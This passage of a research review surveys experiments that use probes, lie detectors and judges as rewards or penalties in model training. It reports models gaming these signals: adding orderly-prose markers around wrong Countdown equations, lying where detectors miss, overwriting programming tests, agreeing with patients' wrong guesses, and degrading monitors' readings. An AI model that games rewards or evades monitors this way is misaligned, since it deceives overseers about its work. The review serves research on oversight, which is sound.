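Correct solutions in the probe's training data tended to be written in orderly prose. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stylistic marker, such as "step by step", "therefore" and numbered steps. The verifier-trained model used two kinds per output on average, and the correlation between this count and correctness was 0.32. After the second probe-reward run, the model used at least three kinds in every output and 4.3 on average, and the correlation was 0.03. In one wrong answer, given 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, this model wrote (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

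This is good evidence that the style changed, but weaker evidence that the style raised the probe's reading. The other run also reached 0.99, but by writing many answers in each output. Adding the markers to wrong solutions and running the probe again would test the explanation directly.

Training could also have raised the probe's reading by changing the activations that the same text produced, without changing the text. This was possible because, in each round, Yeung and Ramaswamy applied the probe to a copy of the model reloaded from the latest checkpoint. Running the final texts through the original model would show how much of the increase came from changes in the text and how much from changes in the activations.

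The KL penalty was too weak to restrain even a slight stylistic preference. As with majority votes, full optimisation multiplies an output's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$ for each extra point of reward, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The Countdown runs used $\beta=0.001$, so at the optimum, a probe reading 0.01 higher would multiply an output's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A run of 100 steps stops well short of the optimum but moves towards it.

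Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat a reward $r$ as a sum of scores for separate concepts, some unintended. If $s_u$ measures an unwanted concept, developers can train on $r-\lambda s_u$ instead, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. In one experiment, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence in 5 per cent of a model's training data, and the correction substantially reduced those traits. For Countdown, $s_u$ could be the count of stylistic markers. Someone has to notice the unwanted concept first, and the correction makes the concept's score a training target too.

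### Pushing the activations along the probe's direction

A probe that predicts correctness may detect something the model uses to get answers right, or only something that accompanies right answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested this by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. At the end of the reasoning, they pushed the activations in the direction that raises a linear probe's reading fastest, let the model continue, and checked the answer. Any large push can disturb a model, so they compared the result with that of an equally large push in a random direction. The table shows percentage accuracy on about 97 partly finished solutions, with the size of the push given relative to the average length of the activation vector.

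| Size of push | Before probe reward: probe direction | Before: random | After probe reward: probe direction | After: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 57.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 25.3 | 21.1 |
| 1 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 22.7 |

Before the probe-reward training, pushing in the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing in a random direction. After training, a push of size 1 in the probe's direction gave an accuracy 8.3 points higher than a random push. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training had made the direction partly causal. As a control, they tested a second direction that also predicted correctness but had not been part of the reward, and found no such gap.

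The evidence for this change is weak. Pushing along the probe's direction raised accuracy by 1.6 points over no push, which is one or two solutions. Most of the gap between the probe push and the random push comes from the random push lowering accuracy to 17.0 per cent. In the control experiment, a random push of the same size on the same model gave 25.8 per cent, so two random pushes differed by more than the claimed effect. The standard error of the gap is roughly 6 points.

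The result from before the training has better support, because a more thorough study found the same thing. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on a version of Countdown in which it marks each time it backtracks. By the end of a solution, probes predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.94. They tried steering with probe directions, with differences between average activations, and with directions optimised to make correct answers more likely. They also varied where, how strongly and how often they steered. None of this helped consistently. One of the best settings corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Steering did change the length of solutions and how often the model backtracked.

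One reason steering might fail is that the equation is usually settled before the push. Making the activations look like those that precede a right answer doesn't correct a wrong equation. But the model may still use the information even if steering fails. It may store the information in several directions at once, or the push may be the wrong size. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a null result from pushes of at most 8.6 per cent of the typical activation length, and tests larger ones in case those were too small. Yeung and Ramaswamy's smallest push was 50 per cent, which may have been large enough to do damage of its own.

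A probe can also combine signals that the model uses with signals that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found features that changed a probe's reading without changing the model's behaviour, and a smaller set that changed both. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical models. Steering failed to correct wrong answers, but erasing the probed information lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The researchers used the signal to decide when the model should decline to answer.

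A reward doesn't have to cause correctness inside the model, however. The verifier works well as a reward even though it plays no part in the model's computation. But whatever raises the score during training must also make answers right, and an AUROC on ordinary solutions can't establish that. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes weak decodability, where a probe works on data like its training data, from strong decodability, where it still works without retraining after someone deliberately changes the input. For Countdown, one could test strong decodability by changing one number in a well-written solution so that the equation fails, then checking whether the probe's score falls.

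### Keeping the verifier in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also designed three ways to use the probe during training without letting it replace the verifier.

In one, the probe supplies the baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward. Instead of averaging the rewards of the other answers in the group, they average the probe's readings $v_j$ on those answers:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}v_j,$$

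where $r_i$ is the verifier's score and $G$ is the group size. A baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the answer itself contributes nothing to the average update, because

$$b\sum_y\pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0.$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A bad probe would therefore make the updates noisier without changing their average. This argument is only mathematical, since Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code but did not run the comparison.

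They did train models with the other two designs. One multiplies the verifier's score by the probe's reading. A wrong equation can then earn at most 0.1, whatever the probe's reading, while a right one with a reading of 0.8 earns 0.8. Right answers can still earn different rewards depending on their readings, so training can still teach the model a style. In the other design, the model writes eight solutions, the probe selects the four with the highest readings, and the model learns from the verifier's scores for those four. If a wrong solution gets a high enough reading to be selected, training makes the model less likely to produce it.

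| Training | First answers right | Answers per output |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 1.83 |
| Verifier × probe | 61.1% | 2.32 |
| Probe keeps four of eight | 59.8% | 0.91 |

Neither design collapsed, but neither clearly improved accuracy. The test had 8,000 outputs, 16 for each of 500 problems, and attempts at the same problem aren't independent. With one output per problem, the $p$-value for the product was about 0.18. The clearer effect was on style, as selection halved the number of answers per output. (An average of 0.91 means that at least 9 per cent of outputs contained no answer.)

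Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that outcomes improve as the probe supplies less of the training signal. Their experiments don't isolate this effect, because every training design that avoided collapse also kept the verifier in the reward. They recommend these designs for tasks without a verifier, such as open-ended writing, but all three designs need one. For such tasks, their results support using the probe only to select among finished answers. The reward runs also covered only one small model, one type of puzzle and one reinforcement learning algorithm.

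Other work supports keeping correctness as a condition for reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run that added rewards for good behaviour to a reward for correctness. The total reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the guide recommends giving the behaviour rewards only when the answer is correct.

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, applied a similar condition to padding, meaning reasoning that a model writes after it could already give the right answer. A solution earned the verifier's reward only if a probe's padding score was below a threshold. On programming problems, the share of outputs with a high padding score fell from 26.7 to 7.6 per cent. This drop is weak evidence because the same probe was used in training, but a GPT-4.1 judge that did not see the probe's score rated 73 per cent of outputs free of padding, against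 49 per cent for a model trained without the filter. The filtered model solved four fewer of the 131 final test problems than the unfiltered one (18.3 against 21.4 per cent).

### Probes that reward corrections of false claims

Factual claims in long answers have no cheap verifier. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as the main reward for this task and did reduce false claims. They worked at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, and trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

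1. The model writes a long factual answer. One probe finds the individual claims, and another estimates how likely each is to be false.
2. If that estimate is at least 0.7, a separate prompt asks the model to keep, withdraw or correct the claim.
3. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores withdrawals.
4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high scores more likely.

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the probes' training data by extracting about 5 million claims from the original model's answers and checking them by web search. It classified 23 per cent of the claims as unsupported, then graded more than 600,000 attempts by the model to correct or withdraw the unsupported ones. Using Gemini directly as the reward for 300 training steps would have cost an estimated $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

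During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model in training. That model could therefore change its reward only through what it wrote. (Parekh and Goyal, who also used a frozen copy, say that this method reads the changing model, but Prasad and colleagues state that it doesn't.)

Training and monitoring together reduced false claims by 58 per cent, from about 17.5 per answer to 7.4. Training alone reduced them by 10 per cent, to 15.8. When the system also inserted corrections and withdrawals into the answer as the model wrote it, the model made fewer false claims in the text that followed, and the number fell to 9.6. The corrections and withdrawals resolved 3.1 of those but damaged 0.9 true claims, and counting the damaged claims as errors gives 7.4. For these results, the probes chose among 32 responses to each flagged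 claim. With the same monitoring and one response per claim, the original model achieved a 31 per cent reduction without any reinforcement learning.

The effect of the probe reward is easier to see in how the model handled false claims that the system caught. With one response each, the original model properly corrected or withdrew 17 per cent of these claims and the trained model 52 per cent, as graded by Gemini. Using the probes to choose among 256 responses from the original model raised its rate to only 34 per cent. Training on the probes therefore improved the handling of these claims more than using them to select responses did, the opposite of the Countdown result.

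The model learned to exploit a remaining gap in the reward, which was always zero for keeping a claim, even a true one. Before training, the model kept about 37 per cent of the true claims the system had mistakenly flagged, and afterwards it kept almost none. In one answer, it said it wasn't familiar with *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case that the user had asked about, and then repeatedly contradicted itself. About 3 per cent of answers with inserted corrections went wrong in this way.

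### Whether the probes stayed informative

Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. If training had changed those activations enough to mislead the probes, the probes should have chosen worse among 32 responses than they did using the frozen copy's activations. In both cases, the chosen responses properly handled about 55 per cent of the caught claims. The detector of false claims also worked about as well after training, catching 62 per cent of the original model's false claims and 61 per cent of the trained model's.

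The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it had not simply stopped making claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9 per cent of the time, and scores on standard benchmarks changed little.

Their results also show that using the probes to choose among 32 responses helped less after training. It raised proper handling from 17 to 31 per cent before training, but only from 52 to 55 per cent afterwards. The trained model's responses may have become too similar for selection to help, or the probes may have become worse at telling good responses from bad ones. Measuring the probes' AUROC on the trained model's responses would distinguish between these explanations.

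Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades, so any errors it makes consistently would affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### Possible reasons for the different outcomes

Both studies used frozen probes, but in *Features as Rewards* the probes read a frozen copy of the model, so training couldn't raise the reward by changing the activations alone. This was possible in Countdown, where the probe read the model being trained. A frozen copy still wouldn't have stopped the Countdown model from writing orderly prose around wrong equations, because the probe can respond to that text whichever copy processes it.

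The probes' training data probably mattered at least as much. The correction probe was trained on nearly 490,000 graded attempts, 73 per cent of which were failed fixes, so its data included many plausible corrections that were wrong. The Countdown probe's training data had no deliberately matched examples of good style with bad arithmetic. A good training set doesn't require a probe, but it is hard to replace. In an earlier version of their project, Prasad and colleagues instead rewarded the model according to its own written judgements, and the model made more false claims.

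They also blocked several easy ways to earn reward. A separate copy of the model judged each response, and vague or off-topic responses earned no reward. Early in training, the model relied heavily on withdrawing claims, which is easier than correcting them. At step 60, it properly withdrew 50 per cent of the caught false claims and corrected under 3 per cent. An adjustable penalty on withdrawals, set to keep them at 40 per cent of responses, then pushed the model towards corrections, which reached 17 per cent by the end of training.

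Training was also gentler, with a KL weight of 0.02, twenty times the Countdown value, and a learning rate a tenth as large. At that KL weight, a difference of 0.01 in reward would multiply an output's odds by about 1.6 at the optimum, compared with 22,000 in Countdown. The comparison is rough because Prasad and colleagues periodically replaced the reference model used to measure the divergence. The larger model may also have had more knowledge to draw on. Lack of ability can't fully explain the Countdown failure, because training on the verifier had nearly doubled the examples-only model's accuracy.

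No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. Repeating the Countdown runs with the probe applied to a frozen copy would be a good start. It would also be cheap, since Yeung and Ramaswamy spent only about $185 on the two reward runs and their evaluation.

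## Detectors of harm, dishonesty and cheating as training penalties

Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward corrections of false claims. Developers can also use a detector as a penalty, lowering a model's score whenever it seems to be giving harmful help, lying or cheating. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows what such a penalty can achieve by itself, because probes supplied the only signal about which behaviour to change.

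The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, worked with three models. They removed Llama 3 8B Instruct's tendency to refuse harmful requests and used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 as it was, since it had never learned to refuse. They wanted both models to stop giving harmful help, and they trained the third, Qwen3-14B, to be more honest.

### A probe inside the loss

For the two models that gave harmful help, the probes learned from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers in a public dataset. At each training step the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and the probes scored the activations at every token. The gradient then passed through the probes into the model's weights. The loss was

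$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\,1+z_k(h_t)\bigr)+\beta\,D_{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\|p_\theta),$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in the answers, $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $z_k$ is the score of probe $k$, which is positive when the probe detects harm. A token stops contributing once every probe scores it at −1 or lower. The researchers tried a single linear probe ($K=1$) and a set of 16 non-linear probes, which flags a token if any one of them fires.

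The second term compares the trained model with the original on ordinary, harmless exchanges. This keeps the model useful, but the term doesn't cover harmful requests, so it doesn't penalize even large changes in how the model responds to them.

The main comparison was between frozen and refitted probes. After every model update, the researchers trained the refitted probes further on the same labelled answers, using the updated model's activations for those answers.

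Suppose harmful answers have an average score of +2 and harmless ones −2, with the boundary at zero. If training lowers all the scores by 4, harmful answers score −2 and the probe loss is zero, although the answers may be as harmful as before. The probe's AUROC doesn't change, because harmful answers still score above harmless ones. Refitting the probe moves the boundary back to the midpoint, and harmful answers score +2 again. The experiments with frozen probes produced roughly this pattern. Scores for harmful and harmless answers fell together, while refitted linear probes turned by up to about 90 degrees as the model changed.

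### Harm and honesty after training

With frozen probes, the probe loss reached zero, but harmful compliance stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much usable help an answer gives to a harmful request. The next table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests that were not used for training or for choosing the final version of each model.

| | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
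|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen probes | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Refitted probes | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| New probes after every update | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The individual figures are rough. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.35 instead of 0.22 for the Llama model trained with one refitted probe, on the same requests. But the gap between frozen and updated probes is much larger than this discrepancy. Continuing from the old probe worked about as well as starting afresh, so the benefit came from keeping the probe up to date.

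Low readings can also be misleading with detectors other than frozen probes. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained coding models with other detectors. Among runs with a median reading of zero, the share of answers that involved cheating ranged from about 9 to 94 per cent, so developers need to check the behaviour itself.

For honesty, the researchers used MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. An answer counts as honest if it doesn't contradict that belief. Refitted probes raised the share of honest answers from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while the trained model explained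 that the animal was real.

These honesty figures are probably a little too high. The researchers saved up to 30 versions of each model and reported the one with the best MASK score among those that kept 95 per cent of the original's general ability. They used the same 100 questions to choose that version and to report its score, so the score is partly due to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a gain of 16 to 28 points, but it makes the ranking of the three kinds of probe uncertain.

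### Fewer harmful answers, but few refusals

The models trained with refitted probes explicitly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests. Some of their answers changed the subject to something harmless. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked harmful but had no usable content. Many, particularly those from Mistral, were broken. One answer to a request for fake customer reviews consisted of an introductory line followed by the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on.

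This happens because the loss penalises activations that look harmful without specifying what a good answer would be. StrongREJECT also gives broken text a low score, because such text is no help to a criminal. The low scores in the table reflect real reductions in harmful help, but they overstate how sensibly the models behave.

The damage was mostly confined to harmful requests. The models' general ability stayed close to that of the originals, and they refused at most 6 per cent of 250 safe requests. The honesty training produced coherent, relevant answers, so training on probes doesn't always break a model's text. The difference may arise because Qwen3-14B could already answer honestly and often did, whereas the other two models had little tendency to refuse that training could build on.

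The improvement was also easy to undo. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The score of the model trained with 16 refitted probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its usual safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. They suggest, but did not test, that further fine-tuning overrides the small set of added weights that held the new behaviour. A developer who used this method would have to repeat the safety tests after any later training.

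### Whether new probes still work

In these experiments, newly trained linear probes could still detect harm and dishonesty after the models had been trained with detector penalties. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harm, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should train on internal signals at all, and one concern is that doing so could leave no working detector.

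These figures show that the models still represented harmful and harmless text differently, but not that the models had improved. New probes did equally well, at 0.85 to 0.90, after the failed training with frozen probes. The test also used answers from the dataset, so it measured how a model represents text it didn't write. A probe used for monitoring has to pick out the model's own bad answers.

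On MASK questions, a probe trained on the usual dishonesty data did worse. Its AUROC was only 0.73 on the original Qwen3-14B, and training the model lowered it only slightly, to between 0.69 and 0.72. A detector that works almost perfectly on one set of lies may therefore be mediocre on another.

### Toxicity, with a probe as judge or as penalty

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared two ways of training on a frozen probe. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, respond to toxic comments from the internet.

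One experiment used the probe only to choose the training data. The original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and the probe was used to pick the least and most toxic of each five. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model on these pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The other experiment trained the model to imitate toxic comments, as a developer might by training on unfiltered social media text, and added the probe's reading to the loss as a penalty.

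| Training | Toxic responses (%) | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22–23 | not given |
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11 | 0.77 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14 | 0.93 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15 | 0.99 |
| Imitating toxic comments, no penalty | 38 | 0.96 |
| Same, one-probe penalty | 35 | 0.97 |
| Same, ten-probe penalty | 35 | 0.96 |

DPO seems to have reduced toxicity, while the penalty did almost nothing. With ten probes averaged, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000 didn't help. Between 36 and 42 per cent of responses were toxic, compared with 40 per cent without a penalty in the same set of runs. This fits the failure of frozen probes on harmful answers. When the probe only ranks responses that the original model has already written, its readings can't become outdated during training.

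The evidence is thin, however. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 comments, so a difference of three points means very little. The text classifier that chose the DPO pairs in the second row also measured the final toxicity, which biases the comparison in favour of that row. AUROC fell to 0.77 in that row even though its training used no probe. If the drop is real, ordinary safety training can also make a property harder to detect, but so few toxic responses were left that the figure may be mostly noise.

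### When lie detectors produced honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied training in which lying is rewarded unless it is detected. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and included the facts in the prompts. A lie detector trained on 5 per cent of the data then helped to label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. These scores represent cheap human raters who prefer a pleasing lie when they don't recognise it, and a more careful reviewer who checks whatever the detector flags.

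If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie is worth

$$-t+2(1-t)=2-3t,$$

which is less than the 1 point for the truth as soon as $t$ exceeds one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore become honest with even a poor detector. With reinforcement learning it took far more than that. Models lied in over 85 per cent of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70 per cent of lies. Training must have favoured lies with a better than average chance of going unnoticed.

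Training with a good detector produced a mostly honest model. The trained model lied in 8 per cent of its answers when the detector caught 95 per cent of lies, and in 93 per cent when the detector caught 57 per cent. The change between these outcomes was sudden, so a developer with a detector near the threshold could get either result.

DPO was much safer. At realistic detection rates, less than 25 per cent of answers were deceptive, and with a detector that caught 82 per cent of lies, the figure was 15 per cent. With that detector, the truthful answer is still labelled as the better one in roughly four pairs out of five, and DPO learns from these fixed pairs without trying out new answers. But the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already lied in 22 per cent of its answers on this dataset, so DPO mostly avoided making the model worse, while reinforcement learning with a very good detector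 clearly made it better.

The KL penalty also mattered when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a penalty weight below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of answers, but a large enough weight brought deception close to zero. With a detector that caught 90 per cent, the weight made much less difference. This protection depends on starting with a mostly honest model, because the penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting one and would also preserve dishonest habits.

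Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, a strong KL penalty towards a trusted model, DPO or a similar method, and a separate detector not used for labelling. A 90 per cent detection rate may not be enough for stronger systems. When they replaced the learned reward model with a more accurate one, the detection rate needed for honesty rose by about 15 percentage points, because the more accurate model could better identify which lies the detector had missed. They tested only one dataset and used a fixed formula in place of human raters.

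The detector could still be useful after failed training. Many answers from the dishonest model scored below the threshold used in training but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms.

### Why accuracy before training predicts little

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) looked for features of a detector that predict success. In their main experiments, Qwen3-4B solved programming problems in a setting where a flaw let a solution replace the tests meant to check it. They repeated each run ten times and counted a run as a failure if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones or the share of correct answers fell below half its original value.

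The experiments used two realistic detectors. One was a probe trained on examples of deception from other tasks, and the other was a judge, the language model Qwen3 235B, which read each answer and rated it for cheating. A flagged answer lost as much reward as a correct answer gained. With either detector, most runs still ended in cheating.

Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by flipping some of the true labels at random, which leaves no pattern in the errors for a model to learn. Simulated detectors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy matched or beat real ones of similar or higher accuracy. They conclude that the kind of errors a detector makes matters more than the number, much as the theory of shared errors suggests for majority votes.

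Part of the difference may be simpler. Let a correct answer earn 1, let a successful cheat also earn 1, and let $p$ be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. Suppose the detector flags a share $r$ of cheating answers and a share $f$ of honest ones, with a penalty of $\lambda$. On average, cheating earns $1-\lambda r$ and an honest attempt earns $p-\lambda f$, so honesty pays better only if

$$\lambda\,(r-f)>1-p.$$

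When cheating began to rise sharply, honest attempts were succeeding about 35 per cent of the time. The table shows the formula's results for the detectors, using their error rates before training.

| Detector | Accuracy (%) | Cheating flagged (%) | Honest answers flagged (%) | Smallest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.81 |
| Random errors | 70 | 70 | 30 | 1.63 |
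| Judge | 86 | 67 | 4 | 1.02 |
| Probe | 76 | 51 | 10 | 1.57 |

At the actual penalty of 1, only the simulated detector with 90 per cent accuracy catches enough cheating to make it not worthwhile, and the judge just misses that threshold. The probe is about as weak as the simulated detector with 70 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was a poor guide partly because it hid how much cheating the detectors missed, even before training. A detector that flags very few honest answers can have high accuracy and still miss enough cheating to leave it worthwhile.

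Comparing two judges gives better evidence that accuracy isn't enough. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same accuracy (85.2 and 85.7 per cent), caught the same share of cheating and flagged nearly the same share of honest answers. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 per cent of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

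### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

The formula also predicts that a small penalty will fail even with an excellent detector. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a good test in *HACKTRACE*, because their detector was very accurate. They gave Qwen3-8B programming problems with a test file it could edit and told it to make the tests pass by any means necessary, which made cheating much more common. The detector reads the model's activations while the model writes code, and gives a score from 0 to 1. They subtracted $\lambda$ times this score from a reward of 1 for passing the tests. For comparison, they did the same with a probe that reads the model's activations after it is asked whether it answered truthfully.

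| Penalty $\lambda$ | Cheating among passing answers, code detector (%) | Same, truthfulness probe (%) | Honest passes among all attempts, code detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 81.3 | 52.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 29.8 | 38.8 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 27.4 |

With a nearly perfect detector and honest attempts that succeed about 30 per cent of the time, the smallest penalty that works should be about 0.7. With the code detector, a penalty of 0.5 had no effect, while a penalty of 1 greatly reduced cheating and eliminated it when training continued for longer. Across the experiments, penalties of 2 or more reduced the cheating share from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent.

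GPT-5.4 labelled the detector's training data and also judged the final answers, so the labels and judgements could share mistakes. Hidden tests provide an independent check. Honest answers that also passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6 per cent of attempts without a penalty to 16–17 per cent with a strong one.

Like the frozen probes, this detector stayed fixed throughout training and read the model's activations as the model changed. It may have stayed reliable because it affected the model only through the reward, with no gradient passing through it. That can't be the full explanation, since the probes in Wong and colleagues' runs also acted only through the reward and still became less reliable. The training data probably mattered too. Jiang and colleagues used about 133,000 labelled attempts by the same model on the same kind of problem, including failed attempts to cheat. Detectors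 trained only on successful cheating were poor at recognising attempts to cheat, with an AUROC between 0.13 and 0.65 on problems with editable tests, compared with 0.96 or more for detectors trained on all attempts.

A penalty can also be too strong. Wong and colleagues measured the ratio of the detector's penalty to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. When this ratio was higher, fewer runs ended in cheating (correlation −0.65), but the probes' readings drifted more. With a penalty proportional to the detector's reading and twice the usual strength, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. At that strength, the penalty had become the main thing to optimise, and solving the problem no longer mattered.

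Jiang and colleagues saw no such collapse even with a penalty ten times the reward for passing, probably because their detector seldom flagged honest work. In the formula, false alarms lower the average reward for an honest attempt by $\lambda f$. With a penalty of 10, that reduction is 0.1 if the detector flags 1 per cent of honest answers, and 1.0, the full reward for a correct answer, if it flags 10 per cent. The largest safe penalty therefore depends mostly on the rate of false alarms.

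### Dropping flagged answers

An alternative to a penalty is to drop flagged answers from the update, so that they earn neither reward nor punishment. Wong and colleagues found that this completely prevented the probes' readings from drifting, presumably because the model no longer gained from lowering them. But some runs still ended in cheating, and the method did not help when judges flagged the answers instead of probes.

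This may be because a probe that catches 51 per cent of cheating misses the other 49 per cent, and each successful cheat it misses earns the full reward. A penalty makes flagged cheating less likely. With flagged cheating merely dropped from the training data, the model still learns to cheat, but more slowly.

Dropping flagged answers makes false alarms less harmful, since a wrongly flagged answer is only wasted, so the detector can be much more sensitive. In a second task, Qwen3-4B answered patients' questions, and a flaw in the reward gave it partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The original probe penalty had not reduced this wrongful agreement. Wong and colleagues lowered the probe's threshold until it caught 75 per cent of such answers, although it also flagged 48 per cent of the others. Together with easier questions and the dropping of flagged answers, this reduced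 wrongful agreement by 22.4 percentage points, with a loss of 1.2 points in performance.

In a third task, writing short biographies, the flawed reward led the model to invent facts. The same changes reduced this problem by only 9 points, and dropping flagged answers was slightly harmful. The probe caught only about 30 per cent of the invented biographies during training, so most stayed in the data.

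### What helped besides a better detector

Easier problems reduced cheating even without a detector. On the hardest set of programming problems, all the runs without a detector ended in cheating, but only 60 per cent did on the easiest. In those runs, cheating started about 70 steps later on average than on the hardest set. In the formula, an easier problem has a larger $p$, which raises the average reward for honest work and reduces the penalty needed.

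A stronger judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier subjects, cut the share of heavily invented biographies by 86.2 percentage points, whereas the original judge had made no difference. This was still less effective than fixing the reward. On average, 32 per cent of the facts in these biographies were correct, compared with 23 per cent before training and 49 per cent for a model trained with a sound reward.

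For the programming task, Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on examples of the actual cheating from three earlier runs. Using the probe as a penalty suppressed cheating, both when they repeated those three runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, the probe's readings for the same text were 0.32 lower on the trained model than on the original model, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it was no longer a trustworthy check on whether the penalty had worked.

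### Unused judges can fail too

A held-out detector may share the weaknesses of the detector used in training. In three runs with Qwen3 235B as the training judge, its accuracy fell by 43 per cent. Wong and colleagues then gave the same answers to three judges not used in training, and found that their accuracy had also fallen, by 34 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and 30 per cent for GLM 5.1. These estimates are imprecise because there were only three runs, and the true losses could be between about 12 and 51 per cent.

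All four judges were language models that read the same text with the same instructions, so their similar mistakes aren't surprising. Wong and colleagues say that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed reliable.

Jiang and colleagues had a better result with detectors that use different evidence. They trained a model with a penalty from a simple detector based on word frequencies. Cheating returned to 46 per cent of passing answers, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. A second detector, which was based on the model's activations and not used in that training, still flagged 96 per cent of the cheating.

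## Written reasoning under training pressure

The detectors in the previous section read finished answers or internal activations. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check that text for signs of cheating. A change that weakens a software test may look like routine tidying, but if the model's reasoning proposes weakening the test because the real bug is too hard to fix, there is little doubt that it is cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

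A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it needs somewhere to keep intermediate results, and the reasoning it has already written serves that purpose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that current models use their written reasoning extensively for this. If a model needs to write down a plan to carry it out, a monitor can read the plan.

But the written reasoning omits much of the model's computation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found reasoning that misrepresented how models reached their answers, even in ordinary use. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to two questions that can't both have that answer. Models trained to reason at length did this less, but still did it. Passing such consistency checks doesn't prove that the text matches the internal computation. Korbak, Balesni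 and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore recommend monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods, and warn that the value of monitoring may be fragile.

Training could stop a model's written reasoning from revealing its intentions. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, advised developers against putting strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning itself, because it is hard to tell when this has happened.

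### Google's accidental penalty

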